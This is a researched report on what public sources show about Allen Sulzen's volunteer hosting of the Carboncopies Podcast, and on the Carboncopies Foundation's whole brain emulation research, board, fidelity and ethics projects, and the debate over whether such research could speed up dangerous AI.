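# Allen Sulzen and the Carboncopies Foundation: what public sources show

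## The Carboncopies Foundation and the people who run it

The Carboncopies Foundation is a volunteer-run US nonprofit that works toward whole brain emulation. No public source found so far documents a role there for Allen Sulzen. A good deal is on record about the foundation itself, but most of it comes from its own newsletters and web pages, and some of those pages are out of date.

Whole brain emulation (WBE) means reproducing the working of a particular brain on a computer or other artificial system, closely enough to preserve its functions. An emulation of one person's brain would have to carry that person's memories, skills and habits, whereas a neuroscientist who simulates a generic patch of cortex wants a model that behaves as such tissue usually does. The organisers of a 2007 meeting on WBE at Oxford described the goal as "one-to-one modelling of the function of the human brain" (Oxford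 Martin School, *Workshop*, 2007). Under the Carboncopies Foundation's definition, an emulation would also generate the experience that the original brain had. Philosophers dispute whether reproducing a brain's function would also reproduce its experience, and none of the engineering described below settles the question.

### From a brain to a working model

The Carboncopies Foundation's *carboncopies org activities*, a page from around 2013, sorts the technical work into four areas: recording the brain's structure, recording its activity, building the emulation, and testing it.

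To map structure, researchers cut preserved tissue into extremely thin slices and image each slice with an electron microscope. Software then traces every nerve cell from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. A connectome shows which cells connect but much less about what each cell does when signals arrive, so researchers also want recordings from living tissue.

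*Carboncopies Connect* (2025), the Carboncopies Foundation's December newsletter, describes a project that did both on the same piece of brain. The MICrONS Consortium showed images to a mouse while recording neurons in its visual cortex by calcium imaging, which makes active cells visible. The team then mapped the same cubic millimetre by electron microscopy and matched the two datasets. The map contains about 200,000 neurons and 523 million synapses (the junctions between neurons), with activity recordings for some 75,000 of the cells. The data take up roughly a petabyte, or a million gigabytes.

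The foundation calls the next step "Translation", which means turning the data into a model that runs. Every simulated neuron needs a rule for converting its inputs into output, every connection needs a strength, and researchers have to infer most of these values. Two groups published attempts on the fruit fly in *Nature* in 2024. Philip Shiu and colleagues modelled the adult fly brain with more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million connections, using a fairly simple firing rule. They fed the model simulated taste and touch signals to predict which neurons would drive feeding and grooming, and experiments later confirmed the predictions. Janne Lappalainen and colleagues modelled the fly's visual system, with 64 cell types and over 45,000 neurons. They fixed the wiring from the connectome and trained the model on natural video to learn the missing values. The trained model detected motion much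 as a fly does, and its predictions agreed with more than 25 earlier studies, although the training used no recordings of neural activity.

These results are good, but the Carboncopies Foundation held in December 2025 that nobody had a validated working model of any brain, even one with a few hundred neurons. Validation is difficult partly because nobody knows the right answer for a real brain. If a reconstruction behaves incorrectly, the fault could lie in the imaging, the tracing or the inferred values. A reconstruction could also pass a handful of tests and still be wrong everywhere else.

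The foundation's largest research project, the Brain Emulation Challenge, is an attempt to get around this. Its software platform, BrainGenix, grows an artificial neural circuit with a known function hidden inside it, then produces the microscope images and electrical recordings that an experimenter would get from such a circuit. Contestants will receive only those data and must use them to rebuild the circuit. The organisers can score the result against the original, first on whether it performs the hidden function and then on how closely its activity and structure match. The foundation concedes that a method that works on synthetic tissue may still fail on biological tissue. But if a method fails on synthetic tissue, the organisers can find out why, which isn't currently possible with real brains.

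The Allen Institute's *how far are we from human brain simulation* (2026) suggests that scientists could re-create the brain function of a small animal within several years, and that human brain emulation might come within our lifetime. The Carboncopies Foundation wants whole brain emulation as soon as possible, but it has also tried to temper excitement about it. Its home page, *Advancing Research and Development for Whole Brain Emulation*, links to a rebuttal of viral posts about an "uploaded" fruit fly.

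### Founded in 2010, tax-exempt since 2017

Sources give two dates for the foundation's beginning, which refer to different events. According to an older version of its website, Suzanne Gildert and Randal Koene founded Carboncopies in May 2010. The current site gives only the year of the founding, but adds that the group held its first online workshop, Advancing Substrate Independent Minds, on June 5. *Invited talk on ethics of whole brain emulation at First Virtual Workshop* (2015), a notice from the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre that had hosted the 2007 meeting, gives the same date for the workshop. That date is consistent with a founding in May.

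The second date is 2017, when the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) recognised the foundation as a 501(c)(3) organisation, which lets American donors deduct their gifts from taxable income. Carboncopies had already described itself as a nonprofit on an old home page with items from 2011 to 2014. It is unclear what legal form, if any, the group had between 2010 and 2017.

The donation site Every.org lists the foundation's full registered name as *Carboncopies Foundation For Substrate Independent Minds Inc* and its taxpayer number as 81-4083638. A "substrate-independent mind" is one that could run on some material other than a biological brain, and the founders used that phrase for their goal in the early years. The foundation is a California corporation. Its profile on Idealist, a nonprofit jobs site, places it in San Francisco, while its Every.org profile mentions both San Francisco and Sacramento.

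Koene is the founder who still holds office. He is a Dutch neuroscientist and neuroengineer with a master's degree in electrical engineering from Delft University of Technology and a doctorate in computational neuroscience from McGill University. According to the foundation's timeline, he came across Joe Strout's *Mind Uploading Home Page* in 1994, while a student in Delft, and proposed the term "whole brain emulation" in 2000. Strout, a software engineer, is now listed among the foundation's team members. The biography on the foundation's site, *Randal A. Koene*, also lists a professorship at Boston University's Center for Memory and Brain, after which he directed the neuroengineering department at Fatronik-Tecnalia, a private research institute in Spain, from 2008 to 2010. Koene also took part in the 2007 Oxford workshop. The biography credits Wikipedia, and the Foresight Institute's *Randall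 A. Koene* has nearly the same wording, so the two should count as one source.

### The board

In July 2026 the Carboncopies Foundation's *Meet Our Team* listed eight board members, five of them with a named office.

| Board member | Office | Background, where the foundation gives one |
|---|---|---|
| Alexander McLin | Chair of the Board | |
| Randal Koene | President and Chief Science Officer | Neuroscientist, co-founder of Carboncopies |
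| Stefania Schino | Chief Financial Officer | Bachelor's degree in accounting and finance |
| Gabriel Johansson | Secretary | Public-sector strategist who has run NGO operations |
| Thomas Liao | Director of BrainGenix | Completed a senior thesis on BrainGenix in 2025 |
| Kenneth Hayworth | | President and co-founder of the Brain Preservation Foundation |
| Alicia Smallwood | | Mathematics student |
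| Keith Wiley | | Doctorate in computer science |

Hayworth's seat reflects a working partnership between the two foundations, which jointly run Aspirational Neuroscience, a prize programme for research on reading memories out of preserved brains. At the Society for Neuroscience meeting in November 2025, the programme awarded four papers $25,000 each, paid to their first authors. It has reserved $100,000 for the first demonstration of decoding a non-trivial memory from a static map of synapses alone. The programme's journal club discusses the nominated papers.

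Much of the foundation's work, like that club, brings people together and teaches them. It holds workshops, lectures at universities, takes interns and has supported doctoral students jointly with their universities. Apart from the Challenge, its main research projects are an update of the field's 2008 technical roadmap and an ethics framework for WBE. It also offers investors, grant-makers and journalists due diligence on claims about brain emulation.

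### Volunteers and their numbers

The foundation describes itself as "100% volunteer-driven", so a title such as Chief Financial Officer does not imply a salaried job. But in the foundation's *Team member search, Nov.2013* (2013), a call for interns and volunteers, the founders said they were particularly looking for people who might move into part-time or full-time careers there.

The Carboncopies Foundation's undated page *Research* states that most of the volunteers were students at various levels of training, and that the group planned the roadmap work partly to teach them the field. The foundation's *November 2022 Newsletter* (2022) describes how the group was organised. At the time, a President/CEO worked with an Executive Committee, and volunteers could apply to an office of operations, a publishing department or an office of research. Open roles included video editing, 3D modelling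 and assisting the ethics team.

Besides the board, the July 2026 team list has 24 team members and seven advisors, among them Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, and Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist. With the board, the total is 39. In December 2025 the foundation put its team at nearly 100 people, and its home page gives a figure of more than 150 volunteers "engaged", which probably includes people who have since left. The public list is therefore incomplete. It may also be out of date, since it still includes Angela Thornton as a researcher, while Thornton's testimonial on the home page describes involvement with the foundation in the past tense.

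The same testimonial shows that the board has changed. Thornton, who wrote a doctoral dissertation in partnership with the foundation, reports having "served on the Board for a time" but is not among the eight members listed in 2026. The testimonial gives no dates for that service, and neither does the Carboncopies Foundation's *Transparency and Trust*, which includes counts of workshops and publications but no accounts or list of officers.

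Tax returns could help date such changes. The IRS's *Copies of EO returns available* explains that anyone can search online for the returns that nonprofits have filed since January 2018. The longer forms, 990 and 990-EZ, name an organisation's officers and directors for the year. A small organisation may file only the 990-N, an electronic postcard that names a single principal officer. No Carboncopies return that names officers has turned up so far, so the July 2026 list is the best evidence of who sits on the board, and the dates its members took office are unknown.

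## What public sources say about Allen Sulzen

According to podcast transcripts, Allen Sulzen hosted the foundation's Carboncopies Podcast from its first episode, in August 2018, until at least March 2019. In the seventh episode, Carboncopies' *Kernel and Neuralink* (2019), Sulzen mentions being "a proud volunteer" at the foundation. No source found so far gives Sulzen's training, occupation or earlier work, or explains how Sulzen became involved in whole brain emulation.

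The evidence that Sulzen was a host is good. Sulzen says so on air, and the foundation lists Sulzen as host of each of the first four episodes, beginning with *Optical Methods for Molecular Connectomics*. But all of this evidence comes from the foundation itself and covers less than seven months.

### Hosting the podcast

Six of the seven episodes are recordings from a workshop the foundation held in 2018. Sulzen introduced each recording, then Randal Koene, who ran the workshop session, took over as speaker or moderator. Sulzen could have made these introductions without attending the workshop or meeting its speakers.

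| Episode | Date | Main content | Sulzen's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 August 2018 | Koene on the case for mind uploading | Opens the series |
| 2 | 26 August 2018 | Kenneth Hayworth on preserving and imaging brains | Reads a summary by Keith Wiley |
| 3 | 9 September 2018 | Anthony Zador on DNA barcodes | Introduces the talk |
| 4 | 3 October 2018 | Adam Marblestone on optical imaging | Introduces the talk, invites volunteers |
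| 5 | 26 October 2018 | Shawn Mikula on imaging whole brains | Introduces the talk, invites volunteers |
| 6 | 21 January 2019 | Mind uploading in film | Interviews Koene |
| 7 | 6 March 2019 | Panel on neurotechnology companies | Reads a summary by Wiley, announces a workshop |

The first date may be wrong by a few days. The transcript of Carboncopies' *This Is Mind Uploading and Why Humanity Needs It* (2018) has "Thur, 18 Aug 2018", but 18 August 2018 was a Saturday.

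Sulzen did not write everything in the introductions. In Carboncopies' *Mapping Connectomes with Ion Beam SEM* (2018), Sulzen reads out an account of Hayworth's work and credits it to Keith Wiley, then the foundation's communications director. The introduction to Carboncopies' *DNA Barcoding and Projectome Mapping* (2018) has no such credit, but its explanation of Zador's method is nearly identical to a passage in Carboncopies' *Transcending Biology*, which the foundation's list of papers attributes to Wiley. The third episode therefore does not show that Sulzen had a background in neuroscience.

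The transcripts directly connect only two people, Wiley and Koene, with Sulzen's work. Sulzen read Wiley's summaries and interviewed Koene, who called it "fantastic that you're doing these podcasts". It is unclear whether Sulzen also chose or edited the recordings.

Sulzen asked listeners to share the show and, in the fourth and fifth episodes, to volunteer for the foundation. The March 2019 episode begins with an invitation to a workshop on whole brain emulation and AI safety, scheduled for 16 March. The speakers announced by then were Ben Goertzel, Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the 2008 roadmap, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Sulzen told listeners how to register, but that doesn't show that Sulzen organised the event.

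### The interview with Koene

Sulzen's own opinions appear in only one episode, Carboncopies' *Mind Uploading in Popular Culture Part I* (2019). Sulzen first asked how Koene became interested in the brain. Koene credited Arthur C. Clarke's novel *The City and the Stars*, in which a computer stores people and whole cities as information, and then explained why memory had long been a focus. Koene considers nearly everything personal about someone to be a kind of memory, including how they walk or play the piano.

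They then discussed *Transcendence*, a 2014 film in which colleagues upload a dying scientist's mind to a computer. Two Berkeley researchers in brain-computer interfaces had advised on the film. Koene thought the early scenes got the basic steps of emulation right, but he could not see how the characters moved so much data through what looked like an ethernet cable. Sulzen suggested that the film-makers wanted something an ordinary viewer would recognise.

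Sulzen also asked Koene to separate mind uploading from the technological singularity, the idea that a machine able to improve itself could soon advance beyond human understanding. Koene thought the film had forced the two subjects together. He said a simple AI with a clear goal could perhaps test each change to itself and keep the ones that helped. An uploaded brain might have no easy way to do this, because a brain has many functions working together and no obvious single score to improve. Koene added that nobody had set out exactly how an AI would do it either.

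Sulzen mentioned being a fan of *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which treats uploading as one of several possible routes to a singularity. Koene had discussed the question with Bostrom at an Oxford workshop before the book came out, and felt the book "glossed over" it. Sulzen agreed that the question deserved fuller treatment.

Sulzen liked *Transcendence* too, and recommended it as a primer on the singularity that was realistic about some of the dangers and benefits, if "a little bit light on the acting". These remarks, made as a host discussing a film and a book, show some familiarity with the debate but don't amount to a position on whether or when anyone should build brain emulations.

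### The research that Sulzen presented

The workshop talks were more technical. Most dealt with the same practical problem, that a whole brain is far larger than anything researchers could map. In the second episode, Hayworth pointed out that well-funded groups were then struggling with one cubic millimetre of cortex. A mouse brain is about 450 cubic millimetres and a human brain more than a million.

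Hayworth proposed preserving brains now and mapping them later. In aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation, a technician pumps the fixative glutaraldehyde through the blood vessels for about half an hour, which locks the proteins in place. The technician then adds a cryoprotectant over four hours so that the brain can be stored at −135°C without ice crystals. A team had preserved a whole rabbit brain this way, and Hayworth's electron microscope images of a small piece showed wiring that could still be traced. Hayworth concluded that the method would "almost certainly" support uploading in the future. This conclusion goes further than the images, which show that the structure survives but not that anyone could read a memory from it.

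To map a human brain, Hayworth proposed cutting it into about 5,000 slabs, each 20 microns thick. A machine would photograph the surface of a slab, strip off ten nanometres with an ion beam and photograph it again, up to 2,000 times. Several thousand microscopes would need several years to finish one brain. Hayworth did not expect a human upload before the middle of the century, and he acknowledged that the whole timeline might be too optimistic by a factor of two or three. He expected a convincing demonstration of memory decoding early in the 2020s, but the Aspirational Neuroscience prize for the first one was still on offer in November 2025.

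In the third episode, Zador said he wanted to avoid tracing neurons through thousands of images. Zador's laboratory uses a virus to give each neuron a random genetic sequence, or barcode. A sequence of 30 letters has about 10<sup>18</sup> possible versions, far more than the number of neurons in a brain. Each neuron copies its barcode and carries the copies along its fibres. Researchers then cut up the brain and sequence the pieces to see which neurons reached each one. According to Zador, one experiment could map about 100,000 neurons in a week for about $10,000. The resulting map, called a "projectome", shows the regions each neuron reaches but not the individual cells it connects with. Zador was still working on a way to identify those cells.

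Carboncopies' *Optical Methods for Molecular Connectomics* (2018) describes how light microscopes could help map the brain's connections. Marblestone explained that seeing every synapse separately takes a resolution of around 100 nanometres, while an ordinary light microscope reaches only 300 or 400. Expansion microscopy gets around this limit by enlarging the tissue. Researchers fill the tissue with a gel, anchor fluorescent tags to it, digest most of the original material and add water. The gel swells to four or five times its former length in each direction, and the tags move apart with it. A second round brings the enlargement to about twenty times. Barcodes that label individual cells could also help catch errors, because if software joins two fragments with different barcodes, it has probably merged two cells. Marblestone and colleagues had tested the combined method partly in simulation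 and had not yet mapped a whole brain with it.

In introducing Carboncopies' *High-Throughput EM and X-Ray Nano-CT* (2018), Sulzen apparently erred by crediting Mikula with having "successfully imaged the whole mouse brain" by serial-section electron microscopy. According to the talk, Mikula had found a way to stain an entire mouse brain and had cut slices across its full width, but had collected only about 6,000 consecutive slices, or roughly five percent of the brain. Mikula said a well-resourced team could finish imaging and reconstructing the whole brain in five years. It is unknown whether Sulzen wrote the introduction or read someone else's summary.

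In the March 2019 episode, a panel discussed what Kernel and Neuralink, two companies developing ways to connect brains with machines, could add to academic research. Theodore Berger, a neural engineer, saw an obvious commercial goal in medical devices but no clear one beyond them. Koene said that a start-up cannot put neuroscience ahead of its survival, even if neuroscience was the founder's reason for starting it. Sulzen introduced the discussion but took no part in it.

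### After March 2019

That episode is the latest dated trace of Sulzen at the foundation, but it does not show that he left. Sulzen signed off the January interview without announcing a sequel, though the foundation's blog billed it as "Part I of II". The second part is not among the nine Carboncopies episodes listed in the podcast directory Castbox. The foundation's page for episode 8, an interview with Wiley about Wiley's book on mind uploading, does not name the interviewer, so there is no good reason to assume it was Sulzen. The foundation's current podcast page credits new music from the tenth episode on, so the series ran to at least ten episodes, but the page names no host.

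Sulzen is also missing from the foundation's June 2019 workshop page, its newsletters of November 2022, May–June 2024 and December 2025, and its July 2026 team page. This is weak evidence that Sulzen has left, because the team page leaves out most volunteers and each newsletter mentions only the people in that issue's news. But Sulzen is not on the July 2026 board list, so there is no basis for calling Sulzen a current board member.

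Older staff pages would be more useful, but the foundation rebuilt its website in 2024 and some of them may be gone. One existed in January 2019, when Sulzen referred listeners to "our team page" for Koene's biography. A surviving copy from that time might also include a biography of Sulzen. The October 2022 and July–August 2024 newsletters are other possible sources. Tax returns are less promising, since nothing suggests that Sulzen ever held an office they would list.

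Until something of that kind turns up, it isn't safe to fill the gaps with details about another Allen Sulzen. The host never mentions an employer, university or home town on the podcast, so the name would be the only link.

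## The roadmap and ethics projects and who is credited with them

Volunteers do most of the foundation's work, so Sulzen might also appear in its research credits. Sulzen is not in any author, contributor or speaker list found for the roadmap update or the Ethics Framework. Koene's name recurs in these lists.

### The 2008 roadmap and its update

Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), the 130-page report that the foundation wants to replace, came out of the 2007 Oxford workshop. It covers the problems of collecting data from a human brain, modelling it and running the model in real time, and attempts a timeline. Carboncopies describes the report as "a compilation of articles", with Sandberg and Bostrom as editors. The thirteen credited contributors are Koene, Kenneth Hayworth, Robin Hanson, Toby Ord, Rebecca Roache, Nick Shackel, Ralph Merkle, Robert Freitas Jr, Todd Huffman,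 John Fiala, Eugene Leitl, Peter Passaro and Bruce McCormick.

The report describes eleven levels of detail at which someone could model a brain, from tracking individual molecules to using a single equation for a whole population of neurons. Finer models need more data and computing power, so the choice of level largely determines how far off whole brain emulation is.

The foundation has tried to update the roadmap more than once. An early project page, *SIM/WBE Roadmap Iteration v3*, gives an expected completion date of around December 2013 or January 2014, but it is unclear whether the group finished that version. The current effort began with an online workshop on 1 June 2019. According to Carboncopies' *Oxford Roadmap Review* (2019), new findings and technologies required an "updated and corrected roadmap". The foundation planned to write it with the Future of Humanity Institute, and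 invited some of the 2007 participants as well as newer researchers. The workshop page names no speakers, so Sulzen's absence from it is little evidence that he wasn't involved.

The group is publishing the new roadmap in sections. It gathers material from experts and workshops, posts drafts online for public comment, and submits some to peer-reviewed journals. The Carboncopies Foundation lists two sections as published, on fidelity and microscopy, and one as a preprint, on philosophy and ethics. Two more are forthcoming, one on the "inverse problem" of working out what a circuit does from measurements of it, and one on proof-of-concept systems. The microscopy section is probably a 2025 paper in *Cell Reports Methods* by Collins, Huffman and Koene, which compares ways of imaging a whole mammalian brain.

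### Why models now worry the foundation more than data

Brain mapping has improved enormously since 2008, but modelling has not kept up. In 2025 a team at the Janelia Research Campus and its collaborators published the first complete connectome of an adult male fruit fly's central nervous system, with 166,691 neurons. Carboncopies calls the conversion of brain data into working emulations "almost non-existent", and blames the validation problem that the Brain Emulation Challenge is meant to solve. Until researchers can tell whether a model is correct, a good test would help more than another map.

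The argument is stronger for flies than for humans. Collaborators on *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) include Niccolo Zanichelli, Isaak Freeman, Philip Shiu and Anton Arkhipov. In a passage quoted in the online essay *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, the report identifies "lack of adequate functional and structural data" as the most fundamental limit on human brain models. Its contributors expect that recording a human brain's activity cell by cell will probably never be possible.

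The Carboncopies Foundation agrees that detailed recordings from living brains are still hard to get. At the foundation's February 2025 workshop, the neuroscientist Konrad Kording argued that inferring function from data is fundamentally hard at scale and the field may need new kinds of molecular measurement. If Kording is right, better tests would show researchers that their models are wrong, but the researchers would still lack the data to fix them.

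### How to tell whether an emulation is faithful

The fidelity section is by Charl Linssen and Koene, both of the foundation. In *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (2025), they assume that whole-brain emulation will work and ask how to judge an emulation's fidelity, meaning how closely it corresponds to the original person. The journal credits both with "Conceptualization and writing" and lists "N/A" under acknowledgments.

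Anyone building an emulation would have to trade accuracy against computing resources in many places. A computer simulates a brain in small time steps, for example. Halving the step typically doubles the computation, but if the steps are too long, neurons start to fire in sync when they shouldn't. Each number can be stored in 64 bits, eight, or even one. A detailed model of a single neuron can have thousands of compartments, and merging them reduces the computation but gradually increases the error. The tracing software also involves a trade-off, because running it longer brings smaller and smaller improvements. If it misses synapses that hold memories, the emulated person could have something like amnesia.

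These choices affect one another and can't be measured in a common unit. Nobody knows whether money spent on more precise numbers would improve an emulation as much as the same money spent on more compartments. Small errors might also add up, which Linssen and Koene compare to the genetics of intelligence, where hundreds of variants each have a tiny effect.

A single score would also hide what an emulation had lost. One emulation of a pianist might have all the pianist's memories but clumsy hands, while another might have perfect technique but no memory of childhood. Their average scores could be equal, but the pianist's family would be unlikely to consider them equally faithful. According to the foundation's newsletter, the paper shows that no single accuracy metric can evaluate WBE. Linssen and Koene are slightly more cautious. They allow for an overall measure, but consider it hard to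 define and offer no formula for one.

They propose a broad set of tests instead, some of the simulated network and some of the emulated person.

| What to compare | Example of a test |
|---|---|
| Network activity | Firing rates, spike timing, synchrony and responses to stimuli |
| Working memory | N-back: notice when an item matches the one shown N steps earlier |
| Attention | Stroop: name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour |
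| Flexible thinking | Wisconsin Card Sorting: change strategy as the feedback changes |
| Movement | Peg boards, typing or playing an instrument |
| Personal memory | Recall of specific events from the person's own life |

The emulation should match the original person's test results, even the poor ones. A faithful emulation of someone with dyslexia would have dyslexia too. Somebody must therefore test the person before the scan, and Linssen and Koene suggest testing the emulation soon afterwards. Being uploaded could itself change someone's personality and desires, and the longer the delay, the harder it would be to tell such changes from errors in the emulation.

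The proposal is still far from a usable standard. It has no pass marks, and its authors don't know which tests are essential or which ones overlap. They regard even a comprehensive set of tests as "necessary, but not sufficient". But researchers can try the idea without a human emulation. One group has already used tests of visual acuity to compare a detailed model of the mouse's primary visual cortex with a simplified version.

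### Cheap and expensive emulations

If fidelity costs money, companies could sell it in grades. Linssen and Koene imagine competing operators that offer different levels of biological detail, running speeds and back-up frequencies. Competition might bring prices down, but someone whose emulation only runs on one company's hardware couldn't easily leave, and a monopoly could charge whatever it wanted.

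For the people emulated, this would be much more serious than having a slow computer. A cheap emulation might leave the person mentally impaired or with a disorder that doesn't occur in nature. Someone who could afford a faster one would have an advantage in business or trading, and could use the profits to buy further upgrades. Security matters just as much. In one of the paper's examples, a virus gets into the system and tortures an emulated person until somebody pays a ransom.

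Linssen and Koene suggest legal minimums for fidelity, back-ups and virus protection, comparable to human rights. They also suggest that emulated people could own the hardware they run on, as people now own their bodies. A legal minimum for fidelity needs an agreed way to measure it, which the field lacks. Ownership and back-up rules look easier to write, since a court could enforce them without deciding how faithful an emulation was.

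### The Ethics Framework

The second project, Carboncopies' *Ethics Framework*, takes up these questions more generally. It has four themes: personal identity, moral status, access and oversight. The foundation's newsletter adds informed consent for patients. The foundation names no individual authors. It credits the framework to a collaboration with its Consciousness & Subjective Experience journal club and invites public comment on what it calls "a living document".

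Identity bears on consent because patients can't properly weigh the procedure without some view on whether the person who wakes up will be them or a copy. Moral status concerns what others would owe that person. If an emulation has interests, switching it off or rerunning it to find a fault could be a serious wrong. Access raises the problem of cheap and expensive emulations again, and oversight covers safety reviews and accountability for the researchers.

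Carboncopies wants answers "before, not after, the technology matures". The foundation began the project partly because it had seen AI developers address ethics only after deployment, and it expects brain emulation to involve patients. Starting early also makes sense because the first human emulations would probably be the most defective, so if emulations can suffer, much of the harm could come before the technology matures.

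A legislature could settle rules on consent and access by a vote, but people may never agree on identity and moral status. Linssen and Koene note that philosophers disagree even about which capacity, such as consciousness or self-awareness, matters for moral status. A workable framework would therefore have to guide researchers while these questions remain open.

The Carboncopies Foundation leans towards the view that a faithful emulation would have experiences, and not merely behave as if it did. In a 2025 summary session for the journal club, Koene presented a model of consciousness called the Transparent Anthropic Coordinate Transformation. On this view, a brain builds a model of the world, places a model of itself inside it, and relates everything else to that self. A system organised like this would inevitably report a first-person point of view.

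This conclusion follows only if there is no experience beyond what the brain reports to itself. A sceptic could accept Koene's account of the reports and still ask whether anyone is having the experience. The foundation concedes that the model doesn't explain the character of individual sensations. The foundation also has a stake in the answer, since its case for emulating patients depends on their experience surviving.

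### The objection that WBE research could speed up dangerous AI

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that the research could do harm long before anyone emulates a person. Its author thinks a complete human emulation would be very valuable, because it would be a powerful mind with human values and might protect humanity from dangerous AI. But researchers would first produce partial brain emulations, such as an accurate long-term model of one neuron, or a method for copying some part of how the brain learns. AI developers could use these to build more capable systems without the human values. Solving between 5 and 95 percent of the problem would therefore do harm, and a project that makes progress is much more likely to end up in that range than to finish.

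The author thinks machine learning makes this worse. When researchers don't know how part of a brain works, they can train a model to fill the gap. The model may perform well without working like a human brain, so capability improves faster than fidelity. One of the essay's examples of such training is Lappalainen and colleagues' model of fly vision.

The author admits to being far from expert in neuroscience and to not having looked very hard for a safer plan. The author also grants that few ideas seem to have passed from brain research to AI so far, and attributes this to neuroscience not having got very far yet. That may be true, but it leaves little past evidence for the central prediction.

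In *Why Whole Brain Emulation isn't a threat to humanity*, the foundation's post on the dangers of WBE, Wong (2024) considers whether an emulated person might turn against everyone else. Wong argues that such a person would get bored, need expensive hardware and attract attention by using so much power. But Wong concedes that nobody understands how speeding up an emulated brain would affect the mind, which fits badly with the post's "almost a 100% certainty" that an emulation won't take over the world. None of this applies to what AI developers might do with partial results.

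The March 2019 workshop that Sulzen announced on the podcast offers a closer reply. *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* (Wiley, 2019) lists Koene, Tallinn, Sandberg and Goertzel as speakers, and Koene, Sandberg, Mallory Tackett, Abolfazl Alipour and Wiley as panellists. Koene raised much the same objection there, that WBE research might reveal the insight that makes superintelligent AI possible. He and Sandberg concluded that it wouldn't necessarily do so. Wiley explains that researchers might copy the low-level behaviour of neurons without understanding the algorithms that make a brain intelligent.

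The essay's author rejects the idea of copying a brain without understanding it, because researchers would still have to test small pieces and fill in gaps, and because a tool that can copy a whole brain can also copy a useful part of one. A commenter in the essay's discussion thread also doubts that anyone could emulate a brain without understanding it. The commenter writes that even the fastest computer can't simulate the individual transistors of the 1972 video game *Pong* in real time. The commenter still defends connectomics, because better maps could help researchers find the circuits behind drives such as compassion, and so help make AI safer.

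Connectomics is the part of WBE research that these critics object to least, but the foundation now thinks the main task is to turn the maps into working models, which is much closer to what the essay warns about. The 2019 reply fits that programme poorly because it relies on copying a brain without learning how it computes. The objection may still fail if partial emulations turn out to be of little use to AI developers, but the foundation would need to argue for that directly. In its summary of the Ethics Framework, the foundation promises safety reviews but doesn't mention the risk raised in the essay.
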